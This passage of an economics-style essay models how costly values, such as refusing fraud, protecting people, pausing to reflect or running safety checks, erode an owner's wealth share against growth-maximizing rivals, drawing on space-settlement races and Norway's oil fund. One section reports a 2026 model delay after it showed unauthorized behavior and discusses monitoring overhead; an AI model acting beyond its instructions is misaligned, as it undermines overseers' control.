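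The same reasoning might apply to a single company, which can choose its trading partners more easily than a country can. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the monopoly lasts another nine months and the company's capital doubles every month, the company ends up with $512 trillion. Davidson originally expected physical capital to take about a year to double just after AGI. He later found faster doubling more plausible, because the company's AI might improve a lot before rivals caught up, but he would still bet against the company overtaking the rest of the world.

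## Growth that ends, and costs put off until then

When growth ends, a constant drag stops reducing the burdened owner's share, and the owner keeps whatever share it still has. The size of that share depends on how much growth remains, which energy use can roughly measure. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶. Growing from present use to the Sun's whole output would multiply energy use by about 2 × 10¹³, which is 44 doublings. With continuous compounding, that would take about 300 years at 10% a year, or about 30 years at 100% a year, with energy use doubling about every eight months.

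Suppose the burdened owner and a rival start with equal wealth, and the rival's wealth multiplies by that factor. The share odds are again *G*^(−τ). With a drag of 1%, they end at 0.74, which leaves the burdened owner with 42% of the combined wealth. With a drag of 10%, they end at 0.047, for a share of 4.5%.

Growth could also continue beyond the Sun. In *Space races*, a study of how fast an advanced civilization could settle the universe, Sandberg (2018) gives star counts of roughly 10¹⁰ for our galaxy, 10¹⁵ for a supercluster of galaxies and 10²² for the part of the universe that probes from here could ever reach. The table assumes that wealth is proportional to the starlight an owner controls, and that the drag takes the same fraction of growth throughout.

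| Where growth ends | Growth factor (*G*) | Final share with a 1% drag | Final share with a 10% drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's output | 2 × 10¹³ | 42% | 4.5% |
| Every star in the galaxy | 2 × 10²³ | 37% | 0.5% |
| Every star in a supercluster | 2 × 10²⁸ | 34% | 0.15% |
| Every star within reach | 2 × 10³⁵ | 31% | 0.03% |

A 1% drag is bearable even in the last row, while a 10% drag leaves very little in every row after the first. Actual growth might be less smooth than this. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* points out that a weak power on Earth could overtake the leading one by being first to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. In that case, when each owner started building would matter more than a small difference in growth rates.

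An end to growth also lets the burdened owner postpone all spending on its values until then. Suppose its 10% drag comes from spending a tenth of its growth on those values. By the time the rival has multiplied its wealth by 2 × 10¹³, the owner has multiplied its own by about 9 × 10¹¹ and spent about a ninth of that amount along the way. If it had waited, it would have kept pace with the rival, and could then spend 19 times the total of what it would otherwise have spent and still owned.

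### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term future, applied this idea to space settlement. He imagined two neighboring civilizations that begin to spread through an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts are growth maximizers who only want to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, little could be done. But an even split without waste could be half as good as a universe entirely owned by the Eudaimonians.

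Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would spread almost exactly as fast as the Locusts. They can do whatever the Locusts do until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start producing welfare. The fastest way to spread is probably to send out self-replicating probes. Each probe lands in a star system, builds more probes from what it finds there, and sends them on. To do this, it needs an AI, maps of the sky and a large technical library, which might be many exabytes. Instructions to produce welfare at the end might add a billionth to that. They could specify the goal, or just require the probe to obey later orders sent behind the frontier.

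Shulman supposed that the extra instructions might slow a probe by only a trillionth, since the engines, shielding and factory equipment could weigh far more than the data. By the time the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a delay of less than four days at nearly the speed of light. Shulman thought chance factors such as meteorite impacts, exploding stars and the uneven spacing of stars would matter far more.

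The Eudaimonians' values are still just as expensive in this scenario, and may take up entire galaxies. But the Eudaimonians do almost all of this spending after the race, when it no longer slows their growth.

### Why the race needs a finish

Shulman conceded that any speed penalty would be too much if unclaimed resources extended without limit in every direction, because the faster probes would eventually enclose the slower ones and take practically everything outside.

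The two-type Richardson model is a simplified version of this situation. Two species spread across an infinite grid as each occupied point passes its species to empty neighbors at random times. Occupied points never change species. Amir, Elboim and Kozma (2026), in *No coexistence in the two-type Richardson model when one side is stronger*, proved that on a two-dimensional grid, two species that spread at different rates cannot both keep growing forever. The slower species may surround the faster one through early luck, but if the faster one gets far enough outside the slower one, it will very probably surround it.

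For grids with more dimensions, *The two-type Richardson model with unbounded initial configurations* (2007) reports a slightly weaker result. If one species spreads at a given rate, both could grow forever for at most countably many rates of the other. A rate picked at random would have probability zero of being one of these.

In the actual universe, the race ends because space is expanding. More distant galaxies recede from us faster, so even a probe traveling at the speed of light could never reach most of them. Sandberg puts the limit at about 15 billion light-years, measured in today's distances.

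Whether that limit comes soon enough depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose the two civilizations start a distance *D* apart, their probes fly in straight lines, and whoever arrives first keeps the place. If the slower probes lose a fraction *p* of their speed, they arrive first only within a sphere around their home region, whose width is:

width of the slower civilization's territory ≈ *D*/*p*

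If the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart and the penalty is a trillionth, the sphere is 10 trillion light-years wide. The reachable universe is so much smaller that the two civilizations split it almost evenly. With a penalty of a billionth, the sphere is 10 billion light-years wide and contains about 3% of the reachable volume. With a penalty of 1%, it is only a thousand light-years wide, a small part of our galaxy.

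So if speed alone decided who arrived first, Shulman's conclusion would fail if the penalty were a thousand times larger than he assumed, which would still be extremely small. Chance makes the conclusion more robust. Losing a billionth of their speed would delay the Eudaimonians by only ten years over 10 billion light-years. If luck varied arrival times by centuries, they would still win nearly half of the races. A 1% penalty would make them 100 million years late, and luck could hardly make up for that.

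### The argument for postponement

Shulman's reasoning applies to any owner with costly values, whether or not it ever leaves the Earth. It has four premises:

1. Growth ends.
2. What the owner values can wait until then.
3. The owner will still want it when the time comes.
4. The fastest strategy neither destroys what the owner wants nor requires acts that it refuses to commit.

If all four are true, the owner can copy a growth maximizer until growth ends. In the meantime it only has to remember its values, so its wealth share stays almost intact.

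The expansion of space is a good reason to think that growth in territory will end. Growth in technology should end too if there is only so much to discover. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) assumes that after a million years of searching, technology hardly improves and is almost equally available to everyone. The economist Robin Hanson does not put great weight on his whole set of assumptions, but he gives it at least a 5% chance of describing at least 5% of our descendants well. Postponing costs could still work if technology kept improving, provided that every owner shared in the improvements.

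Growth may resume after the point where an owner expects it to end. An owner that started spending freely once it had its part of the Sun's output would see its share of wealth fall again if its rivals expanded to other stars.

### How long the wait would be

An owner can postpone creating happy lives in the distant future, but not feeding somebody who is hungry today. Even when a goal can be postponed, the owner has to be patient enough to wait. If the value it places on the outcome is proportional to the resources it devotes to the goal, waiting is worthwhile only while those resources grow faster than the owner discounts the future.

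With growth at 10% a year, most owners would pass this test. It is much harder to pass in space, because the volume a probe can reach grows with the cube of the time since launch, so its yearly growth rate is 3 divided by the number of years. That is 3% after a century, but only 0.0003% after a million years. An owner that discounted the future by just 0.001% a year would stop waiting after about 300,000 years, when its probes had barely left the galaxy.

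Most places don't have to wait for the whole race to finish, which helps Shulman's argument. A star system has little more to contribute once it has launched its probes and the frontier has moved too far ahead. Sandberg uses an estimate of about 40 years for putting a new system's resources to work. Systems behind the frontier could still help for a while, for example by building giant telescopes and sending advice to the probes ahead. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to do this as long as the gains were worth more to them than the resources it took, and to cut back well before the last galaxies were claimed.

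Waiting also benefits an owner that wants to run as many computations as possible, perhaps because it values digital minds, since the same energy can power more computation once the universe has cooled. Sandberg cites an argument that most of the value of the universe's resources comes from using them in the far future, and that using them too early could reduce that value by a factor of 10³⁰. If that is right, a patient owner would want to wait even without a rival.

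### Whether the owner would still want it

Hanson largely agreed with Shulman's argument in 2012. An owner who controls a large part of the frontier at the start can control a large part of the unburned resources at the end. To do so, the owner has to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use each place only once that place is too far behind the frontier to affect the competition there. Hanson warned that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. One reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

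Shulman thought that machines could keep their goals for a very long time. Living things evolve because they make errors when they reproduce, while computers can correct errors by comparing several copies of the same data. That should make lasting changes many orders of magnitude rarer than in biology.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts that error correction could almost eliminate random copying mistakes, but doubts that this would be enough to preserve values. He worries that some agents who, like the Eudaimonians, care about things such as love, art, play and friendship could come to care only about multiplying as they learn, mature, enhance their abilities or encounter new ideas, even without copying errors. Preventing this might require a civilization to forbid experiments and social change altogether, and Bostrom thinks such a static world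 would itself be undesirable.

Changes in values can matter even if they are rare. According to Bostrom, the original values last only if at least as many agents return to them as abandon them. Otherwise the losses accumulate. Suppose that in each generation, 1% of the settlements that still have the original values lose them for good. After 50 generations, 61% of the settlements would still have them. After 1,000 generations, only 0.004% would, even if the converts grew no faster than the rest.

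The number of generations depends on how far a probe travels between stops. Sandberg suggests that stops around 300 million light-years apart may be reasonable, in which case crossing the reachable universe would take about 50 generations. If probes stopped every ten light-years, the journey would take more than a billion generations, and almost any rate of change would be too high.

Bostrom also describes a future in which agents still care about good lives but never act on it. To stay competitive, they might have to keep those inclinations "perpetually suppressed", and an observer could not tell them from growth maximizers. This would happen if growth never ended, or if they had to keep up with their rivals in weapons after it ended.

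### What the fastest strategy uses up

Waiting until growth ends to spend on one's values is pointless if the race to grow destroys the resources at stake. Hanson (1998) explains how this could happen in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In his model, colonists with varied values act independently and spread from star to star by launching "seeds", much like Shulman's probes. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed systems, so each system goes to whoever arrives first, and the race has lasted long enough for the fastest colonists to be in front.

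Now suppose that each frontier colony's seeds started more than one new colony on average. A colony could trade part of that increase for speed by launching sooner, when it has built fewer seeds, or by aiming them farther away, so that more of them die on the way. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. Others could then overtake them in the same way, until there was no increase left to trade. In the end, each colony puts everything it gains into reaching the next stop, launching many seeds of which, on average, exactly one survives to start another colony.

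Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The trunks represent resources that take too long to exploit for someone in a hurry, which might include most of a star's light or much of its mass. These resources could be very useful to an owner who wanted a long-lasting civilization. A race of this kind would therefore destroy only part of what the Eudaimonians want, and perhaps not the largest part.

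Someone would have to stay behind to use what was left. In a 1998 exchange about the paper, Wei Dai asked Hanson whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders, so that the interior might remain relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay that way for very long. In his 2008 chapter, he writes that competition at the frontier only weakly penalizes colonists who leave a few settlers behind, because the diverted resources are tiny and already too far back to affect the race. The settlers could then develop their own system and send seeds to nearby deserted systems.

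According to Hanson, each group's share of the settled region would depend on its share of the frontier multiplied by the fraction of systems where it left settlers. This could favor the Eudaimonians. Suppose the Locusts make up 90% of the frontier and leave settlers in 1% of the systems they visit, while the Eudaimonians make up 10% and leave settlers in 20%. The products are 0.9% and 2%, so the Eudaimonians end up with 69% of the settled region. A growth maximizer that cared only about advancing the frontier would leave much of the territory it reached to others, unless it also wanted to hold territory.

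In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith considers a harder case, in which competitors burn each galaxy to reach the next one perhaps 1% faster. He calls these competitors "locusts" too. A rival that wanted to make paperclips would dislike burning galaxies as much as the owner does, since a burned galaxy can't be made into paperclips, so the two could agree to stop. The locusts have no reason to agree, because they don't want the galaxies for anything else. The owner can either burn galaxies too, destroying what it hoped to enjoy, or refuse and fall behind.

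The owner might burn only the galaxies that it passes early on. The region within half the distance to the edge of the reachable universe contains only an eighth of the volume, so burning everything there would leave seven eighths. But if the owner then stopped burning, it would cover the remaining distance 1% more slowly and reach the most distant galaxies some 75 million years after the locusts. To reach them first, it would have to keep burning until very near the end, sparing only the last galaxies on each route, because there is nothing beyond them to reach.

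Sandberg argues that a civilization would gain very little by burning galaxies for speed. In Hanson's model, seeds make short journeys with many stops, and at each stop they can trade resources for speed. But Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong argued in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that any civilization able to travel between stars could also travel between galaxies, in which case probes could fly most of the way without stopping. If a civilization could convert mass into energy perfectly, one solar system's worth of mass would be enough to send thousands of tons of probes toward every star in the reachable universe at 96% of the speed of light. Beyond some speed, collisions with dust and radiation would destroy the probes, however much energy their owner had. Sandberg concludes that the race would consume only a very small part of the resources it opened up.

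That is good news for an owner who wants to enjoy the galaxies afterward. But Sandberg also finds that if two groups start from the same place at the same time, and each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources wins everything. It sends equally heavy probes to the same destinations at slightly higher speed. If a small drag on growth had reduced an owner's share from 50% to 42% by launch, that owner could therefore lose every distant galaxy. The advantage disappears once both groups' probes have reached the highest speed they can survive.

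A weaker group might still win by surprise. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. The other group would need 361 years going directly, but it can arrive after 214 years if it first gathers resources from nearby stars and then launches faster probes. Sandberg calls the first group's choice a major strategic mistake, since it could have seized those nearby stars itself.

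### Acts the owner refuses

The fastest strategy may also require things that the owner would not do even temporarily. A commenter on Shulman's argument suggested that the probes might be conscious. If every probe that ran out of energy felt something like starvation, an expansion meant to create happiness would first create a great deal of misery, particularly if nearly all probes failed, as in Hanson's model. Shulman replied that probes would be mostly engines, fuel and shielding, with little computing power compared to what the Eudaimonians would build later. Even if the control programs suffered about as much as possible, he did not think their suffering would change the conclusion much.

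This reply would satisfy an owner who adds up happiness and suffering, but not one who refuses to cause suffering for the sake of a later benefit. The second owner would have to design its probes differently and accept any loss of speed. Because the Eudaimonians can spare so little speed, even a modest redesign could put them at a serious disadvantage.

Thinking carefully before acting may be another such cost. A comment on the version of the talk that Carlsmith posted on the EA Forum suggests that a race to launch probes could put people who want to reflect longer at a disadvantage. If a rival launched a century earlier at the same speed, it would arrive everywhere a century earlier. Waiting makes sense only if it leads to faster probes. By Sandberg's formula, a probe launched a year later would make up the delay over a billion light-years if the wait raised its speed by a billionth of the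 speed of light. An owner could therefore make up a year spent improving its engines, but not a year spent on moral philosophy, unless its engineers kept working meanwhile.

### Keeping what one has claimed

The argument for postponement also depends on the owner being able to keep what it has claimed. If attackers could take a galaxy using few resources, an owner that turned its galaxies over to welfare would soon lose them. Sandberg assumes this will not happen, because a defender about to lose could destroy its own resources, leaving the invader with less than it used in the attack. Hanson likewise expects that even a moderately developed system could defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take, although long-distance weapons might still destroy it.

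Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least with locusts. A commenter on the EA Forum disagreed, estimating that unrestricted competition with locusts would lose only about 20% of the value of the future. They thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space in most respects. They argued that things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly. In their view, whoever gets somewhere first can defend it with a small fraction of the resources there, while attackers would need far more. As a counterargument, they said the most efficient structures might be too large to dodge incoming weapons, in which case defenders would have to do without them.

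The 20% figure follows if locusts take everything where attack is easier and nothing where defense is easier. But defense protects only what an owner already holds, so locusts could still win races for unclaimed galaxies. If they won 10% of all galaxies in these races, the expected loss would be 28%. If they started with half of all resources, the expected loss would be higher still.

Some dangers do not involve conquest. The commenter thought there was maybe a 40% chance that an advanced civilization could trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. Nobody would gain resources by doing this, so the commenter counted it separately from defense. An owner who only had to outlast growth maximizers might still lose everything to a rival with a different aim.

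Rules that divided up the sky in advance would remove much of the danger. The farthest distance a probe can ever reach is roughly proportional to its speed, so the volume it can reach is roughly proportional to the cube of its speed. If each owner had its own part of the sky, one whose probes were 1% slower than its rival's would fill about 3% less space, whereas without a division those probes would lose almost every race.

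A growth maximizer that expected to win would have little reason to agree to such rules, so others might have to impose them. Hanson thinks they could do so only for a limited time. While growth near the Earth is still fast, later and richer expeditions can overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once that growth slows and enough colonists are far enough away, threats and rewards from home no longer reach them. Sandberg, too, warns that the waste could be enormous if a civilization has bad rules or none when its settlements lose contact with one another.

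## Sorting the costs that values impose

What a cost scales with usually determines its effect. A cost that stays the same size while the owner grows passes the finite-sum test and has a level effect. One that grows in proportion to the owner's wealth has a growth-rate effect, and one that grows in proportion to a rival's wealth can bankrupt the owner. An owner that can postpone a cost until growth ends keeps nearly all of its share until then, whatever the cost scales with. Unless other figures are given, the examples below use two owners that each start with 100 units and grow at 10% a year under constant returns.

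Christiano and Carlsmith have both listed costs that values can impose. In his 2019 post on strategy-stealing, Christiano mentions that humans are fragile and that people have scruples about how they acquire resources. He accepts that such scruples could violate the strategy-stealing assumption but expects the effect to be small. In Carlsmith's longer list, an owner with good values may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, and the most competitive strategy may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. The owner may also have frail human bodies to protect, may spend resources to keep its values from drifting, and may hold values that are harder to argue for than its rival's. It may stop to think when a less cautious rival acts immediately.

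How much Christiano's "small" cost matters in the long run depends on whether it reduces wealth once or slows its growth. A one-time loss of 1% stays at 1%, but growing at 99% of a rival's rate lowers the ratio of one's wealth to the rival's by about a fifth by the time the rival's wealth has grown by a factor of ten billion.

### Supporting people and giving money away

Suppose an owner with $10 trillion promises to keep a million people well off, at $100,000 each per year. This costs $100 billion a year, which is 1% of the owner's initial wealth. The payments can't wait, because the people have to eat now. But a fund of $1 trillion would cover the payments forever, so the promise is equivalent to a one-time loss of 10% of that wealth.

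If "well off" means keeping up with the economy, the people's income has to rise as fast as the owner's wealth, and keeping the promise costs 1% of that wealth every year. The first payment is still $100 billion, but after a century the owner has 37% of its rival's wealth instead of 90%. Population growth can have the same effect. If the owner feels responsible for everyone's descendants, and some of them are digital people who can copy themselves as quickly as factories can build machines, the number of people to support may grow as fast as wealth does.

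A promise to give people a fixed fraction of all wealth can mean several things:

- The owner could hand over a tenth of its capital once, which is a level effect. The recipients could then reinvest the capital themselves.
- It could pay out 1% of its own wealth every year, which is a drag of 10%.
- It could pay out 1% of *everyone's* wealth every year, including its rival's. This begins at 2 units a year and bankrupts the owner after 69 years, because the payments keep growing while the owner falls behind.

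Giving away a tenth of one's income every year eventually lowers the odds more than giving away half of one's wealth once, although it looks less drastic. The single gift halves the odds at once, while the yearly giving takes 69 years to halve them and continues to lower them after that.

Repeated gifts from wealth can slow an owner's growth, while giving from income can amount to a one-time loss if it stops. An owner who gives away a tenth of its wealth every time its rival's wealth doubles reduces its own growth rate by about 15%. An owner who gives a tenth of its income for forty years and then stops suffers only a one-time loss, but the size of that loss depends heavily on how fast wealth was growing. The loss is 33% at 10% growth and 98% at 100% growth.

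Most gifts could wait until growth ends, except those for people in need today. If a gift goes to somebody who shares the owner's values and reinvests it, the owner's share of wealth falls, but the share that serves those values does not.

### Refusing profitable investments

An owner who refuses a class of investments can put the money into the best permitted alternative, so it loses only the difference in returns. Suppose the refused investments earn 10%, the best permitted ones earn 9.8%, and both can take any amount of money. The growth gap is then 0.2 percentage points, a drag of 2% on the growth rate.

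Most investments can absorb only a limited amount of capital. If the refused class can absorb only 5 units and earns two percentage points more than anything else, the rival gains an extra 0.1 units a year. At 10% growth, that is worth the same as one additional unit at the start, so the refusal lowers the owner's odds by about 1% in total. The refusal has a lasting effect on growth only if the refused opportunities grow along with the economy or new ones keep appearing. Objecting to one kind of mine will probably have a level effect, while an owner who objects to machines that can suffer might have to turn down a profitable new design every year.

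Refusing some investments can slow growth even if they earn no more than others on average, because the owner's returns fluctuate more when there are fewer investments to choose from. If yearly returns follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the fluctuations reduce long-run growth by half the variance. An increase in volatility from 15% to 16% a year would reduce growth by about 0.16 percentage points. Records of how excluded investments have performed can show how large the total gap has been.

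The owner can rarely postpone this kind of cost, because it objects to the way it would get rich. The exception is harm that it is willing to cause now and repair later. An owner might drain a wetland and restore it after growth ends, if restoration is possible and its price rises more slowly than the owner's wealth. A substitute that earns as much as the refused investment would eliminate the cost.

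### Refusing fraud and force

A rival that gains a little from fraud every year, in proportion to its wealth, has a steady growth advantage over an honest owner. Rare windfalls can also have a growth-rate effect, rather than just a level effect, if they keep recurring in proportion to wealth. If the rival gets a chance about once a century to increase its wealth by half through fraud or force, this adds an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to its growth. Ten such windfalls reduce the honest owner's wealth relative to the rival's by a factor of 58.

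Windfalls have a level effect if they stop or if they do not grow with the thief's wealth. A rival that steals 5 units every ten years gains no more than it would from starting with 103 units instead of 100. A level effect can still be a disaster, because a rival that seizes power once and takes everything reduces the odds to zero permanently.

Rare windfalls are also hard to detect in advance. Carlsmith warns that the success of liberal economies over the past hundred years is weak evidence about which political strategies are most competitive. If a windfall came at random about once a century, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in a given hundred years.

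Penalties can reverse the advantage a rival gains from fraud. Suppose fraud earns the rival 3% of its wealth each year, but each year there is a 5% chance that it is caught and loses half its wealth. On average, the rival ends each year with 0.4% more wealth than if it had been honest. But because gains and losses compound, its long-run growth rate is half a percentage point lower, and an honest owner would eventually overtake it.

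### One pause or many

Pausing once to reflect has a level effect, but pausing before every step has a growth-rate effect if each step multiplies the owner's wealth by about the same factor. Suppose the owner pauses for a month before each doubling, and growth ends when the rival controls the equivalent of the Sun's output. The owner ends up with 41% of the combined wealth if growth between pauses is 10% a year, and less than 4% if it is 100%.

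An owner can avoid most of the cost of reflection by thinking while its AI systems keep investing. Reflection on how to finally use the wealth can wait until growth is over. The owner must reflect on an irreversible step before taking it, but might need less time for each new step if it remembers its earlier conclusions.

Caution may also prevent more loss than it causes. A month's pause at 10% growth lowers the odds by 0.8%. If the pause removes a 2% chance of a mistake that would cost the owner half their wealth, it is worthwhile for growth alone. At 100% growth, the same pause lowers the odds by 8%, so the owner would need some other reason to value caution.

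AI companies provide a current example of both kinds of delay. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company scrapped the release after researchers raised safety concerns. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior.

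On its own, this would be a level effect. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already slowed one release that August. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. If every release is slower, the effect could be on the growth rate.

Whether safety checks have a level effect or a growth-rate effect depends on whether they lengthen the time between releases. Suppose a company would otherwise release a model every 26 weeks, each better than the last by the same factor, and safety checks add two weeks. If the company works on the next model during the checks, every release, including the tenth, comes two weeks late. This is a level effect as long as growth does not accelerate. If the next model has to wait for the checks to finish, releases come every 28 weeks,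 so the tenth is twenty weeks late and the growth rate is 7% lower.

Some of OpenAI's other precautions recur with each piece of work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports a computing overhead of about 20% for the company's new monitoring. If growth came entirely from computing, and a rival did no monitoring, that overhead would be a drag of about 17%. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This documentation might cost far less than monitoring, and a company could reuse much of one document in the next.

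The example illustrates this kind of cost but does not measure how much wealth OpenAI lost. Releasing a faulty model might have cost it more than waiting did. Part of the cost is an alignment tax rather than a values tax, since even a growth maximizer would not want an AI that goes beyond its instructions. The values tax is only the cost of the extra caution that comes from caring about harm to others.

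### Protecting people and values

Defending fragile people can be the most dangerous cost of all. Suppose the threat to them grows with the rival's wealth, so that the owner has to spend an amount equal to 1% of *its rival's* wealth on defense every year. If the two otherwise grow equally fast, the odds change by:

yearly change in odds = −0.01

The odds therefore fall by the same amount each year, from 1 at the start to 0.5 after fifty years and zero after a hundred.

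This assumes that defense costs double when the rival's wealth doubles. If they rise only with the square root of the rival's wealth, they grow at 5% a year. An owner who starts by spending 1 unit a year then needs a fund of 20 units to cover them, a one-time loss of 20%. A shelter that works against any attacker would cost a fixed sum. Only the extra cost of protecting people counts, since the rival must also protect its factories and computers.

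How many people the owner needs to protect depends on its values. An owner that wants living people to decide what its wealth is eventually used for might need to keep only a small group safe, while one that cares about everyone alive has many more people to protect.

Caring about people also makes an owner vulnerable to blackmail. A rival could threaten those people and demand whatever the owner can afford, so the payments would rise with the owner's wealth. If the owner pays its rival 1% of its wealth every year, its share of all wealth falls by 1% a year, from 50% to 18% after a century. If it wasted the money instead, its share would be 27%.

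Persuasion works the same way if the rival's values are easier to argue for. Suppose that each year, people who control 0.5% of the owner's wealth adopt the rival's values and take their wealth with them. The owner's share falls from 50% to 30% in a century, even though nobody has spent anything. The loss would stop if the only people left were those who couldn't be persuaded.

An owner that wants its values to survive may have to check every AI system it builds. A rival that does not care what values its successors have can avoid this expense. If the checks add 1% to the price of every new machine, they cause a drag on growth of about 1%. If the owner instead checks each new design once and copies it exactly, the cost may have only a level effect. Suppose a check costs 1 unit, and an owner that starts with 100 units needs a new design each time its wealth doubles. The checks then take 1%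 of its wealth, then 0.5%, then 0.25%, and never more than 2% in total.

The owner cannot postpone these checks until growth ends, because its values might have changed by then.

### Costs that research makes cheaper

Some costs fall as technology improves. Suppose that making products without cruelty costs an owner 2% of their wealth in the first year, and that research reduces this percentage by a twentieth every year. The yearly percentages add up to 40, so the odds never fall below about 67% of their starting value. The cost therefore has a considerable level effect.

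Improvement may depend on experience instead of time. If the drag is 10% during the first doubling of the rival's wealth and falls by a fifth with each further doubling, the owner loses half a doubling in total. The odds then settle at 71% of their starting value, however fast wealth grows.

The result depends on how far and how fast the cost falls. If it never drops below 0.1% of wealth a year, perhaps because humane farms always need more space, the odds keep halving about every 690 years. The share also goes to zero if research slows so much that the cost falls only as 1/*t*. But an owner who can do without the product for a while can wait until it is cheap.

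Cheaper methods do not narrow the growth gap of an owner that has promised to spend a fixed percentage of its wealth. If it spends 2% a year on preventing cruelty, research lets it prevent more cruelty for the same money, but the gap remains two percentage points. For cheaper methods to narrow the gap, the owner would have to promise a specific result instead of a percentage.

### Values that pay, and rules that bind the rival

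Only the net cost relative to the rival affects the owner's share. If refusing fraud lowers an owner's growth rate by half a percentage point, but the resulting reputation attracts business that adds 0.3 points, the growth gap is 0.2 points. If the reputation added more than half a point, the honest owner would gain share.

In a December 2025 keynote, Beren Millidge argued that cooperative values evolved because they helped groups compete. People who work together can defeat people who fight one another, and many human values help keep cooperative groups stable by leading members to punish cheats. Millidge expects this to hold as long as nobody is far more powerful than the rest, both sides can gain from trade, and they meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. AI systems that could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them might have less use for a general rule against it.

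The condition about power is a problem for a burdened owner because a rival that has become rich enough may no longer need anyone's trust. But Millidge points out that being "more powerful than anybody" is far from being "more powerful than everybody". Until a rival is more powerful than all the others combined, they can unite against it.

In nature, the success of one species can favor others that specialize in countering it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. If this applied to owners, the growth gap would shrink as the rival's share increased. Suppose the rival's growth advantage is one percentage point minus 1.25 points times its share of wealth. The advantage disappears when the rival has 80%, so the burdened owner keeps 20% permanently.

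A benefit has to scale in the same way as the cost it offsets. If an owner's good reputation doubles its wealth once, but its scruples lower its annual growth rate by half a percentage point, the slower growth will erase the whole benefit after 139 years.

A rule that binds both owners can remove the gap. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI had decided to pause some work, while its competitor Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough and that it didn't need to slow down. If both had been growing at the same rate and had paused for the same time, neither would have lost ground. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, proposed shared safety standards for the industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the proposal,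 the company argues that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to competitors.

Even a shared rule may affect owners unequally. If it takes the same percentage of everyone's growth, everyone grows more slowly, and the odds change only to the extent that growth rates already differed. If it costs everyone the same fixed sum, it is harder on the smaller owner. Suppose one owner has 50 units, the other has 100, and each must pay 1 unit a year. Each must set aside 10 units to fund this, so the odds fall from 0.5 to 0.44. A rule also helps only while someone enforces it, because a rival that secretly ignores it gains an advantage over every owner who complies.

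The table below sorts the main costs, assuming that the rival bears none of them and the value brings no offsetting gain.

| Cost | What it scales with | Can it wait? | Usual effect | What would change the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a fixed population well off | Nothing | No | Level | Numbers or living standards that rise with wealth |
| Paying people a fixed fraction of the owner's wealth every year | Owner's wealth | Only if they can | Growth-rate | One handover of capital instead |
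| One large gift | Owner's wealth on that date | Often | Level | Repeating it at every doubling |
| Giving a tenth of income every year | Owner's growth | Often | Growth-rate | Stopping at a set date or total |
| Refusing a class of investments | Owner's wealth | Rarely | Growth-rate | Limited room in the class, or an equally profitable substitute |
| Refusing fraud that gives a steady advantage | Rival's gains | No | Growth-rate | Penalties or lost trust that outweigh the gains |
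| Refusing force that brings rare windfalls | Number and size of windfalls | No | Level, if they end or stay the same size | Windfalls that recur and grow with wealth |
| One pause for reflection | Growth during the pause | Sometimes | Level | Further pauses |
| Reflection before every step | Number of steps | Not before irreversible steps | Growth-rate | Thinking while investment continues |
| Defending fragile people | Rival's wealth | No | Bankruptcy | Defense costs that grow more slowly than wealth |
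| Checking AI systems for changed values | Number of new machines | No | Growth-rate | Checking designs instead of copies |
| A cost that research makes cheaper each year | A falling fraction of owner's wealth | Often | Level | A minimum cost, or research that slows down |

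## How large such costs have been

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global refuses to own certain companies on ethical grounds, and its manager reports each year how this has affected returns. Few other owners have measured the cost of such exclusions for as long. The fund invests the state's oil revenue for present and future Norwegians and is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, with about $2.1 trillion in more than 7,000 companies.

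### Norway's oil fund

The fund excludes companies on ethical grounds for what they make or how they behave. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2024* lists the product-based exclusions as certain weapons, tobacco, cannabis, and coal above set thresholds. Conduct-based exclusions cover severe environmental damage, human rights violations, and gross corruption. The manager measures the cost by comparing the fund's equity benchmark, the list of shares it is meant to track, with the same index before any exclusions.

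According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* (February 2026), the benchmark has returned 2.42 percentage points less since 2006 than it would have without exclusions, or 0.03 points less a year. Product-based exclusions cost 3.51 points, mainly because weapons makers did well and partly because tobacco companies were excluded. Conduct-based exclusions added 1.10 points, with the largest contribution coming from the exclusion of companies for severe environmental damage.

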